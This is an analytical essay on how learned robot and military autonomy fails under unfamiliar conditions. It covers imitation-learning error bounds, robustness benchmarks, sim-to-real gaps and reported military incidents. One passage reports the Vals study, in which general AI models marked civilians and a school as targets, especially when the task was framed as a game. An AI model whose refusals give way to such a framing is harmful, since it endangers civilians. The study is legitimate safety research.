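Suppose a journey has T steps, and each step costs 1 if the vehicle is off the track and 0 if it is on it. J(π) is the expected total cost of the learned policy π, and J(π*) is that of the human driver π*. Developers compare the two on situations that the human driver got into, and find that the policy picks a different action with probability ε per step. In outline, the argument runs:

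1. Until its first mistake, the policy acts just as the driver would. It stays in the driver's situations, where its chance of a mistake is ε per step.
2. After a mistake, the vehicle may be in situations without training data, so nobody can say how often it will err there. In the worst case, it is off the track for all the remaining steps, which are at most T.
3. The first mistake can happen at any of T steps. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T × ε × T.

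This gives

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, the extra cost would be only Tε.

If ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, which is 100 seconds of driving at ten commands a second, we would expect one bad step without compounding. The bound is uninformative here because it allows 1,000 bad steps, which is the whole journey.

The bound in the proof is loose, and we can calculate the worst case more exactly. Suppose the vehicle has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step, mistakes occur independently, and it never recovers from its first one. Over 1,000 steps, it has a 37% chance of finishing without a mistake (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and spends 368 steps off the track on average. Over 100 steps, it spends about 5 steps off the track on average. A journey ten times as long therefore leads to about 75 times as many steps off the track, which is close to the hundredfold increase that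 growth with the square of T would give.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that there are problems in which the extra cost really does grow with T², so nobody can improve the bound in general. But vehicles often do recover from small mistakes. Suppose that one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the human driver takes over straight afterwards. Suppose also that the policy's error rate is ε in the situations that it gets into itself, and not just in the driver's. Then

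J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The proof starts with the human driving the whole way, then hands over one more step to the policy each time. Each of the T handovers adds at most uε. If a wrong turn of the wheel takes five steps to correct, then u = 5, and the journey of 1,000 steps has at most five extra bad steps. If a wrong turn can tip the vehicle over, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 1,000. Linear growth therefore depends on mistakes being recoverable, which they may not be in a cleared lane through a minefield.

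The remaining problem is to get a low error rate on the robot's own path. Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a policy on human driving.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the human what she would have done in each of them.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, train again, and repeat.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

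J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

Here ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected, and O(1) is a constant that does not grow with T. If ε_N is still 0.001 and u is 5, the example again has about five bad steps plus the constant. However, ε_N may be higher than the original ε, because one policy now has to fit both ordinary driving and recoveries. The proof also assumes unlimited data in each round and a convex, bowl-shaped penalty, which neural networks do not normally have. The experiments, including steering in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros., suggest that the method can work anyway.

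DAgger is awkward to use on a heavy vehicle because a half-trained policy has to drive it, though a human driver can take the controls part of the time in the early rounds. The driver also has to say how she would have steered while the vehicle was not responding to her. The method removes only the shift that the policy itself causes. If all the practice drives take place on sand, the new data will contain many recoveries on sand but no driving on snow.

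### Controlled experiments in simulation

Most of the controlled evidence on robot policies comes from simulated robotic arms. A simulated arm is quite different from a vehicle in a desert, but a simulator lets researchers change one condition while keeping the others fixed.

Fei and colleagues tested ten policies under seven kinds of change: camera viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background, image noise and the layout of objects. The policy π0 succeeded in 94.2% of attempts under the original conditions. Its success rate fell to 79.6% under changed lighting, 15.8% with a moved camera and 6.6% when the arm started from a different position. UniVLA's success rate fell from 95.2% to 4.3% when the camera moved. Some of the changes were large, although Fei and colleagues call them modest. They moved the camera up to twice as far away and through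 angles of up to 75 degrees.

*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) summarises several benchmarks as showing that policies are usually more sensitive to changes in the camera and starting positions than to changes in lighting and background. In *RoboLab* (2026), another simulation study, policies succeeded in 90 to 100% of attempts under shadows, colour changes and 500-fold changes in brightness, but success often required the wrist camera to stay close to its normal position. Moving the camera probably does more harm because it changes which movement reaches an object seen at a given position in the picture, while a darker picture still shows the object in the same place.

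In 2,000 trials of OpenVLA-OFT per condition, Fei and colleagues found that pairs of changes reduced performance more than their separate effects would predict. Real conditions usually differ from training in several ways at once. For example, a vehicle on a night march through dust has poor light, a noisy image and perhaps a camera knocked out of alignment by rough ground.

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, left the tasks alone and changed only the robot. They altered eleven properties of its hardware, including camera mountings, calibration, the strength with which the arm carries out commands, and wear on the gripper, each at five levels of severity. Across 881,500 episodes with nine policies, success fell as follows (the percentages cover the eight policies that ran every task):

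| Severity | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (%) | 93.2 | 91.4 | 84.5 | 76.7 | 59.1 | 50.9 |

Level 1 is ordinary drift, such as a camera twisted by two degrees, and does little harm. At level 3, moving the external camera alone reduced the success rate to 44.8%. Rough ground, recoil and hurried repairs all move sensors on military robots, and a soldier who replaces a camera bracket may not realise that this changes the policy's inputs.

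Cui and colleagues found that noise in the arm's reported position had no measurable effect. One policy did as well as before on one group of tasks even when the position report was completely corrupted, so it had probably been locating the arm by camera all along. When they added two centimetres of noise to the controller's own estimate, which made the arm move wrongly, success fell from 96% to 47%. A policy that ignores a sensor is unaffected by faults in it, but also cannot use it as a backup if the camera fails.

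### Where newer policies have narrowed the gap

LIBERO-Plus, which has 10,030 test variants, has become a common benchmark, so its results can be used to follow progress over about a year. The table gives success rates in percent. The policy in the middle column was trained on more than 20,000 varied simulated demonstrations, while ABot-M0, a 2026 policy, had no extra training on varied scenes.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT version (Fei and colleagues) | The same after varied training (Fei and colleagues) | ABot-M0 (*RoboSeed* (2026)) |
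|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6 | 92.8 | 65.7 |
| Arm's starting position | 21.7 | 30.3 | 60.8 |
| Wording | 81.0 | 85.8 | 83.9 |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Object layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | 79.1 |
| All variants, including image noise | 67.9 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Other policies from autumn 2026 do better still. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% under the original conditions and 87.8% over all the variants for a policy trained on the standard demonstrations. That is a drop of about 10 points, compared with about 27 for the best of the policies that Fei and colleagues first ran on the benchmark. *One View, One Action* (2026) reports a similar total, 88.1%. Small differences between such papers mean little, because these two report scores of 85.7% and 77.4% for the same competitor, π0.5.

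Progress has been uneven. ΔWAM succeeds in only 60.9% of attempts when the camera moves. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy whose success rate falls by less than two percentage points when the lighting, background or image noise changes, but from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moves. An average over seven kinds of change can hide such a weakness.

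A benchmark also covers only the changes its designers included. *ViewDreamer* (2026) points out that LIBERO-Plus moves the external camera but not the wrist camera. When Cui and colleagues moved the wrist camera, the success rate of π0.5, the policy with the best overall score in their study, fell from 96.9% to an average of 67.4% over the five levels they tested.

### The gap between simulation and reality

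A simulator replaces the real h and g with approximations ĥ and ĝ. The difference is a distribution shift that affects every policy trained in simulation, even before weather or an enemy adds to it. *X2Real* (2026) lists sensor noise, contact mechanics, control delays and the quirks of particular hardware as things that trials on physical robots include without anyone having to model them. Reinforcement learning can make the gap worse because it searches for whatever earns reward. If the simulated tyres grip slightly too well, the policy with the highest score may corner faster than real tyres allow.

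Even an apparently minor difference in timing can matter. Cui and colleagues took policies trained at 20 commands a second and ran them at other rates, from 5 to 100. Cosmos Policy fell from 97.3% to 41.9% on average, while π0.5 fell only to 84.6%. The images were normal, but the arm's movements no longer had the timing that the policy had learned.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang et al., 2026) tested policies on physical robots at 124 sites, including offices, parks, homes and factories. In September and October 2026, evaluators at each site made up tasks with whatever objects they had. They ran two systems on the same task without telling the scorer which was which, and collected 5,699 comparisons. No system succeeded in more than 13% of attempts in any category of task. Success was 30.7% on the tasks evaluators had rated easiest and 0.4% on the hardest. General-purpose models such as GPT-6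 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as specialised robot policies, so greater general ability had not fixed the low success rates.

In a separate set of trials, Nguyen and colleagues gave each policy 100 demonstrations of a task, recorded on the same robot and at the same site as the test. The best policy then averaged 84% on one type of arm and 94% on a two-armed robot. The tasks differed from the improvised ones, so we cannot attribute the whole improvement to familiarity. Still, the contrast suggests that a company's demonstration on its own test ground may overstate how well its robot would perform elsewhere. The ranking of policies also changed substantially between the two sets of trials, so good results under familiar conditions were a poor guide to which policy would do best elsewhere.

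The walking robot in the study, a Unitree G1 humanoid, completed none of its five tasks with any policy, even after 100 demonstrations of each. On average, the policies got through 13 to 23% of the steps. A legged robot has to keep its balance while it handles objects, which gives errors another way to compound. But these tasks combined walking and handling, so the result does not mean that learned walking by itself fails as often. Drones also operate in a closed loop and depend on cameras, but the percentages for arms do not carry over to them. Centaur's three flights in a Gripen are better evidence for aircraft, though three flights is a very small sample.

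### What training can do

Developers can make a policy less sensitive to shift in several ways. Let ξ be a set of conditions, such as friction, lighting and camera angle, and let L(θ, ξ) be the average penalty for a network with parameters θ under those conditions.

Domain randomisation means varying the simulator. For each training run, the software draws a new ξ at random, and training minimises the average over all the draws:

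min_θ E_ξ[L(θ, ξ)]

A policy cannot rely on one exact camera angle if the angle keeps changing during training. With enough variation, the real world may look like another variation of the training conditions. Fei and colleagues applied this idea by varying their demonstrations, which produced the large gain under camera changes in the table, from 55.6% to 92.8%. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reports that training on varied data raised its policy's total from 80.2% to 91.8%. Its lowest score, 71.0%, was for changed starting positions.

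Varied training prepares a robot only for the kinds of change that its developers include. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with the version that Fei and colleagues had trained on varied scenes. When the external camera was twisted, the varied training raised success from 70.1% to 86.7%. It made almost no difference (67.3% against 66.3%) when a calibration error sent the arm in a slightly wrong direction but left the images normal. Developers could add calibration errors to the simulator too, but they would have to anticipate them first.

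A second approach is to collect more varied data from more places, robots and tasks. Real recordings have an advantage over simulation because they contain effects that no programmer modelled. Zhou and colleagues suggest that more varied data, together with a larger network, explain why π0.5 tolerated displaced objects better than π0. In the hardware tests, π0.5 averaged 84.6% and π0 averaged 75.2%, but it is unclear how much of this difference came from the data. Fei and colleagues also credit varied data for the robustness of π0 and a related policy, π0-fast, but their own results fit that explanation poorly, since π0-fast kept 66.4% with a moved camera and π0 only 15.8%. Collecting more varied data cannot capture a vehicle that the enemy has not yet shown, and it does not help with a concept shift, where the correct answer for the same image changes.

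Random draws rarely hit the worst conditions, so some developers search for them deliberately. Training then minimises the largest penalty in a set Ξ of conditions instead of the average:

min_θ max_{ξ∈Ξ} L(θ, ξ)

Langford (2022), in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, used a related method on image-recognition networks. His program started with random simulated raindrops on a lens, repeatedly altered them, and kept those that affected the network in the most varied ways. After 30 rounds, the drops it kept were large and near the centre. Retraining on these drops improved the network's accuracy on images with simulated rain, but so did retraining on random drops. The search is most useful when failures are rare enough for random sampling to miss them. It does not protect against conditions outside Ξ, such as mud in this case, and a policy trained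 for the worst case can become too cautious in ordinary weather.

In reinforcement learning, developers can also add a constraint. Besides the reward r_t, each step has a cost c_t, for example 1 if the vehicle tips over, and training looks for the policy with

max E[Σ r_t]  subject to  E[Σ c_t] ≤ d

The software raises the penalty for tipping over until the average rate of tipping over falls below the limit d. This is better than guessing a fixed penalty because the developer can state the acceptable rate directly. But the limit applies to an average over the training conditions, so a policy could meet it and still tip over often on steep, wet slopes. The average also excludes any conditions missing from the simulator. Hodge and colleagues write that full assurance of such a policy would require exploring every combination of state and action, which is impossible for a vehicle outdoors.

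Finally, a robot can adapt on board. If the vehicle turns less than expected from its steering command, its software can infer that the ground is slippery and adjust the next commands. This addresses changes in g that the camera does not show. Simple feedback sometimes achieves much of the same effect. X-VLA, one of the policies in the hardware tests, outputs the position the arm should reach, while many others output the next small movement. It succeeded in 97.6% of attempts without the calibration error and 96.8% with it. Cui and colleagues think a fixed goal lets the arm keep correcting the remaining error, whereas errors in a series of small movements add up.

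Adaptation needs time and a signal that conditions have changed. A vehicle learns that a slope is icy by starting to slide, which may be too late, and it cannot tell from its own motion that the truck ahead has changed sides. Adapting with new demonstrations, as Nguyen and colleagues did, requires a human operator and 100 recordings per task at the place of use. An army can arrange this at a depot but can hardly do so on enemy-held ground.

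## Failures in military trials and in combat

In a military trial or a battle, unlike in a simulator, several things tend to change at once. A boat may stop because a network misread the waves, two programs exchanged the wrong message, a battery overheated, or somebody loaded the wrong settings. More varied training data might help a network read waves, but it would not stop a battery from overheating. To show that a learned component was at fault, an investigator would ideally replay the recorded inputs and confirm that the component gave a wrong output while everything around it worked. Armed forces and companies rarely publish such evidence, so outsiders must rely on officers' remarks, leaked summaries and wreckage.

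### Missiles seen from above and tanks in snow

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described the clearest public failure of a learned component, which occurred in a test of an experimental target-recognition program (*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Defense One, December 2021). The program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It was then given data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above, and was right about 25% of the time.

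The 90% in the article's title is the program's confidence, not a measured success rate. An officer who relied on it would expect about 10 wrong answers in every 100 and get about 75. Simpson found this gap more worrying than the low accuracy.

He blamed the training data. His explanation is credible because the program did well on familiar data and badly on unfamiliar data, and he had no obvious motive to exaggerate a failure in his own service. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so we cannot tell which mattered most. He also gave only a rough percentage, without the number of images. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot whom the article cites, attributes such failures to training data with too many images from one vantage point. Armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery but little else, and they cannot easily photograph Russian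 or Chinese missiles from new angles.

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that snow also made Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to find targets in imagery with AI, worse at recognising tanks. This fits a covariate shift, since snow changes only the tank's appearance. The same year, the New York Times found that Maven was having mixed results in Ukraine, although it had helped Ukrainian forces to target the enemy, according to the Kyiv Independent.

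The Pentagon expanded Maven despite these weaknesses. Air Force Times reports that Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it an official program of record and pushed every branch of the armed forces to adopt it. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how American forces then used it in the 2026 war against Iran. Maven's developers may have since fixed its problem with snow, but they have published no later figures that show whether they did.

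### Drone boats in Navy trials

In May 2025, more than a dozen uncrewed boats shut down during a US Navy test and became a hazard to other vessels. They were running Lattice, command-and-control software from the defence company Anduril, according to Sherwood News's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* adds that the boats idled automatically because they had not followed their instructions. The automatic stop therefore seems to have worked as intended, but because the boats all used the same software, they failed together and were left drifting among other ships.

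Sailors towed the boats to shore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. In a follow-up report, four of them warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected, according to a Journal passage quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports that Anduril attributes the episode to a software fault that it fixed before testing resumed. A wrong configuration is a human or integration error, and nobody has publicly claimed that a trained network caused the episode.

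Two more accidents followed that summer. In one, a support boat was towing an autonomous vessel made by BlackSea Technologies when the vessel suddenly accelerated, capsized the support boat and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention. Some weeks later, in July, a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another drone boat ran into it. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, identified the makers as BlackSea and its rival Saronic. The Maritime Executive (2025) describes footage in which the moving boat approaches at high speed, hits a wave, rides over the other's foredeck and appears to carry on.

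One anonymous person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. This would be an integration fault, in which two products may each work alone but fail when connected. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit afterwards paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the autonomy software suppliers. L3Harris said it stands behind its product, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause.

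The collision required two failures, since one boat stopped and the other did not avoid it. If the moving boat relied on a trained detector that failed to recognise a stationary grey hull, a learned component was partly to blame. But the boat may have had no such detector, someone may have switched it off, or a person may have been steering. The published accounts are consistent with any of these explanations.

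### Anduril's aircraft

In November 2025, a US military plane released an Altius, Anduril's winged surveillance and attack drone, over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The drone dived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled down in another test soon after. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites an Air Force test summary for both crashes, so they are well attested, but it reports no cause for either.

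A video of an earlier crash, at an army exercise in Hohenfels, Germany, in January 2025, shows a Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter, spinning out of control and landing hard near soldiers. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed. A spokesman for the US 10th Mountain Division, which was involved, said the Ghost X had performed strongly but needed better power management in extreme cold. The Journal's investigation also covered engine damage, which had a mechanical cause, on Anduril's uncrewed fighter, and a counter-drone system that crashed and started a 22-acre fire at a California airport.

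Anduril's experience in Ukraine is more relevant to unfamiliar conditions. Early in the war, it sent about 40 of its original Ghost drones, which struggled against Russian electronic warfare. Someone with direct knowledge told Reuters that Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and satellite-navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans. The drones were operating in conditions their designers had not planned for. However, a hand-written navigation program also fails without a satellite signal it needs, so this case does not show that learning failed. Anduril says that nearly everyone had trouble with jamming at the time and that the Ghost X, delivered in December 2023, corrected the faults.

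Anduril acknowledges the failures. "We do fail … a lot," it wrote, adding that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites. In its view, critics have picked out a few bad days from a deliberately rough test programme. This is a reasonable point, because harsh testing breaks more aircraft than gentle testing and may lead to a safer product. In support, Anduril says that one Army brigade flew nearly 400 sorties with the Ghost X and that 13 units flew it for more than 1,200 hours in a year. Its defence would be much stronger if it also said how many of those flights went wrong.

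### Heat and radio at Fort Irwin

The US Army held its largest Project Convergence exercise at Fort Irwin, in the Mojave Desert, from 20 to 29 July 2026. DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*, an official Army release, reports that about 10,000 people tried out more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations. The Wall Street Journal published a much less favorable account in October.

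凤凰网's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the Journal's article, describes temperatures near 43 °C, overheated servers, and batteries that ran out and would not recharge. Soldiers draped T-shirts soaked in ice water over faulty antennas. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett was flying an Anduril drone that should have circled continuously, but the sun forced it down. He said a gust could push the drones into a hillside, and they lost their signal behind the peaks. Minval, an Azerbaijani outlet that also summarises the Journal, reports that crews flew the drones for at most half their maximum flight time, to save the batteries and avoid losing aircraft.

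The drones' batteries, cooling and radios failed, and no learned component was flying the aircraft. Minval presents these failures as proof that American AI systems cannot fight, but it also reports that the drones were not fully autonomous and that AI gave their operators no help. Some of the trouble came from the absence of autonomy, since a drone that can navigate for itself does not have to land or crash when a mountain blocks its radio.

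Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* confirms the hardware problems, mentioning trouble with lithium-ion batteries and an unidentified drone that malfunctioned early on. It also describes some successes. A Shadow drone kept its connection when the opposing force tried to disrupt its frequencies, and an Altius searched for potential targets before someone directed it towards one. The Army's own articles are little help in checking these reports. For example, DVIDS's *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6* praises the command network but came out on 24 July, five days before the exercise ended.

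### Drones that choose their own targets

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that an experimental AI system had guided it without any human control. Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026) sets out the evidence, which comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators:

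- The drones, of a type called Molniya, had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none was transmitting radio signals.
- The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars.
- The memory was not encrypted. Ukrainian experts found terrain images for navigation, and code that, they said, listed the kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

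According to this reconstruction, a person programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and its software chose a target there, probably propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching its target.

The evidence for autonomy is fairly strong, because the missing antennas and the radio silence support the same conclusion as the code. Meduza notes that officials showed reporters the computers from two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. The Ukrainian officials also have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, and no outsider has published an examination of the code.

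It is harder to say what failed. The drone's navigation apparently did, though a pilot can also hit a building by mistake. There is no evidence that the recognition software mistook people for propane tanks. The people who sent the drone chose a petrol station in a city as its target. An explosion among full propane tanks might have killed more people than the miss did, so a more accurate drone would not necessarily have been safer. The main cause of the deaths seems to be that choice of target, although an error in the final approach determined who died.

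Ukraine has tested similar weapons. Digital Trends reports that Ukraine has sent fully autonomous systems to attack fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. The former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the Times that those tests had killed no civilians. It is unclear how he could be sure if the drones had no video link, which is likely under jamming.

That problem is especially clear in an older account that Ukrainian drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi gave New Scientist. About two years earlier, he said, a unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar launched ten quadcopters in a "Terminator" mode. They flew to a set area, used AI to search for targets and attacked whatever they found, with no link or video. Piloted drones sent afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", 24 Канал reports. Nobody has released footage or other proof, and the experiment was not repeated,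 reportedly because Ukrainian rules require a human to make the final decision.

Even if the story is true, it is little evidence of how reliable the drones are. Other weapons were firing in the same area and could have caused the damage. Two or three victims also leave most of the ten drones unaccounted for, unless several attacked the same target. The rest could have crashed, flown off or hit something that nobody inspected. Kokhanovskyi is not a neutral witness, because he builds autonomous drones and told the journalists that he would like to see fully autonomous use.

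### A school in Minab and the Vals tests

On 28 February 2026, an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school is next to a military compound, but a wall had separated the two for years. Bloomberg later blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Some staff at the responsible US command had reportedly relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System to select targets. Its maker, Palantir, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence its software was at fault.

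The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, points to old databases and an overlooked note that identified the building as a school. If that is correct, a better image-recognition network might not have helped, because the records were already wrong and nobody corrected them. The Pentagon says it is still investigating.

Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, used the same school in a study it published later in 2026. It tested general-purpose models that answer questions about text and images and were not designed for weapons. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* describes how the researchers built a virtual battlefield in eastern Ukraine with about 200 drone camera views, used an image model to make the pictures more realistic, and added real drone footage from YouTube. They then tested 14 models from companies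 including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that the models usually refused to decide on a strike, so the researchers asked them to mark potential targets or just report whether people were visible. Some models repeatedly marked ambulances, medics treating the wounded, journalists in press vests and soldiers with their hands up as potential targets. Telling a model that the scene came from a computer game made it more likely to comply. GPT-6 Astra selected at least one target in 6% of the drone trials without that claim and 92% with it.

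For Minab, the models received satellite images from 2024 and 2025, one showing children in a playground. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials (69%), according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*. OpenAI's models never marked it in the ordinary version, but marked it in 28 to 41% of trials when the researchers described the task as a game.

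The 69% rate comes from 32 trials, so chance alone leaves a range of roughly 51 to 82%. All the trials concerned one school, which Vals chose because a real strike had hit it, so they do not show how often a model would mark other schools. The scoring may also overstate the models' failures. A school counted as marked if a model's box covered the building, so a box drawn loosely round the neighbouring compound could count. A planner who used that box as a target area would still endanger the school.

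Anthropic told journalists that the examples clearly break its rules and that the study measured image recognition, not performance in a real operation. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that the company also said today's most advanced systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Vals does not claim to have measured accuracy in combat. The models are too slow for real-time use on a drone, and the study covered commercial versions, which may differ from any that companies supply to armed forces.

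Vals warns that developers may soon use general models to label combat video in bulk, and then train smaller targeting networks on the labels. A small network trained on pictures of ambulances labelled as military trucks would repeat the mistake on board a drone. It would still pass its tests if the same general model had labelled the test pictures.

### Guidance that worked under jamming

There are credible reports of onboard guidance working where radio and satellite signals did not. In April 2024, an unnamed source told CNN, as quoted by the Kyiv Independent, how some Ukrainian attack drones stayed accurate under jamming. Each drone carries a computer with satellite and terrain data and follows a preset flight plan. Its software works out the drone's position by matching camera footage to the stored images. This matching uses no radio signal, so a jammer cannot interfere with it. The source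 claimed accuracy of a few metres but did not give the number of flights or misses.

The drones in Zaporizhzhia are physical evidence of a similar method. They carried stored terrain images but no antennas, and several reached the city without contact with an operator. It is not known how many set out and got lost on the way, or how much of the image matching relied on machine learning.

Other successes are not evidence about learned guidance, though people may cite them as if they were. The Shadow at Fort Irwin kept its radio connection, which shows only that the radio worked. 凤凰网 reports that American forces in the Iran war used a Saronic boat to rescue a stranded helicopter crew. It also reports that they had great success with LUCAS, a cheap attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed, but a drone can fly to fixed coordinates without a trained network.

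Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting works in massive offensives where the targets are not camouflaged. This partly describes the weapon's operating conditions, but it also implies that the targeting may not work against an enemy that camouflages its forces well enough.

### Causes compared

The table sorts the cases by the cause that best fits the published evidence.

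| Case | Likely cause | Did a learned component fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force missile detector, 2021 | Unfamiliar input | Yes |
| Project Maven in snow, 2024 | Unfamiliar input | Very probably |
| Original Ghost in Ukraine | Jamming and terrain its makers had misjudged | No evidence |
| Ghost X at Hohenfels, 2025 | Hardware (rotor) | No, according to the maker |
| Boats running Lattice, 2025 | Software fault, perhaps in the configuration | No evidence |
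| Boat collision and capsizing, 2025 | Integration fault and human error | Unknown |
| Altius crashes, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fort Irwin, 2026 | Hardware (heat, batteries, radio) | No evidence |
| Minab strike, 2026 | Outdated data and human error | Disputed |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Intended behaviour with bad effects, plus a navigation error | Unclear |
| Vals tests, 2026 | Misread images and weak refusals | Yes, but not in a weapon |

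Learned components clearly failed in recognition tests on stored images, where testers knew the right answers and could count the mistakes. There is no comparable evidence that learned components caused any of the crashes and collisions. They may cause few accidents, perhaps because the vehicles still contain few of them, but it is equally possible that nobody outside the project can separate the possible causes of a crash. Misidentification alone does not prove that learning was involved, since American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 using older, rule-based software.

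### What the public record can prove

Databases of AI incidents do not solve this problem. The OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) describes the boat accidents as "AI-related malfunctions" in an AI-generated summary. The OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025) classifies crashes of autonomous drones as AI malfunctions because the drones are AI systems. By that reasoning, the broken rotor at Hohenfels would also be an AI malfunction. A count of such entries would include any accident to a machine that contains AI, whether or not the AI failed.

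No one can calculate a failure rate. Anduril told Reuters that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but DroneXL (2025) notes that the company gave no success rate, and Reuters could not find out how many flights had failed. Ukraine's armed forces declined to discuss the equipment's performance, citing secrecy laws. Even the users may not know the failure rate in combat, because a one-way drone that never reports back might have misread its target, lost its way or been shot down by a machine gun.

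Publicity distorts what does come out. Let f be the true failure rate, a the chance that a failure reaches the press and b the chance that a success does. The share of failures among the reported outcomes is then

f·a / (f·a + (1 − f)·b)

Public reports can make a robot seem more or less reliable than it is. The press is more likely to cover crashes than uneventful flights. If a robot fails 1% of the time, and the press covers half of its failures but only 1% of its successes, about a third of the reports will describe failures. Armed forces and companies, by contrast, advertise their successes, such as the flights of the X-62A, a modified F-16 flown by learned software. If a company publicizes half of a robot's successes but only 1% of its failures, a robot that fails a third of the time will appear to fail about 1% of the time.

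Most of the witnesses also have something to gain. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, has accused established defence contractors of using unfair tactics, according to Semafor. He may be right about their motives, but a leaker's motives do not change the record of a crash in an Air Force test summary. Statements against a speaker's own interest deserve more weight, which is one reason to believe Simpson about the missile detector. Accounts also change as outlets repeat them. Minval, for example, reported overheated batteries as an AI failure.

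A single well-documented failure can disprove a general claim. The missile detector's failure showed that a network's confidence is not a safe guide to its accuracy in new conditions. The jammed Ghosts disproved the assumption that a drone that flew well on its maker's test range was ready for Ukraine. But to establish how often a robot fails, outsiders would need the number of missions, the conditions of each and the number that went wrong. No army or company has published all three for any of these systems.

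## Mathematical proof about learned components

Formal verification can establish a claim about a learned component without counting missions. It is mathematical proof that a system satisfies a written specification under stated assumptions. For a neural network f, the specification consists of a region X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and the claim to prove is

f(x) ∈ Y  for every x in X

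A verification program searches for an input in X whose output falls outside Y. If it finds one, the developers can run this counterexample through the network to confirm the fault. If it shows that no such input exists, they have a proof that covers every input in X, including the infinitely many that nobody will test. The program can also run out of time before reaching either result.

### Interval bounds by hand

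Suppose a tiny network sets the supply vehicle's speed from two numbers between 0 and 1, the visibility x₁ and the grip of the ground x₂. It has two ReLU units (rectified linear units), which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0:

z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
y = z₁ − z₂

The output y is the commanded speed. A negative speed would send the vehicle backwards, perhaps into soldiers walking behind it, so the developers want to prove that y ≥ 0. The simplest method follows the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

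1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so z₁ does too.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so z₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. y therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

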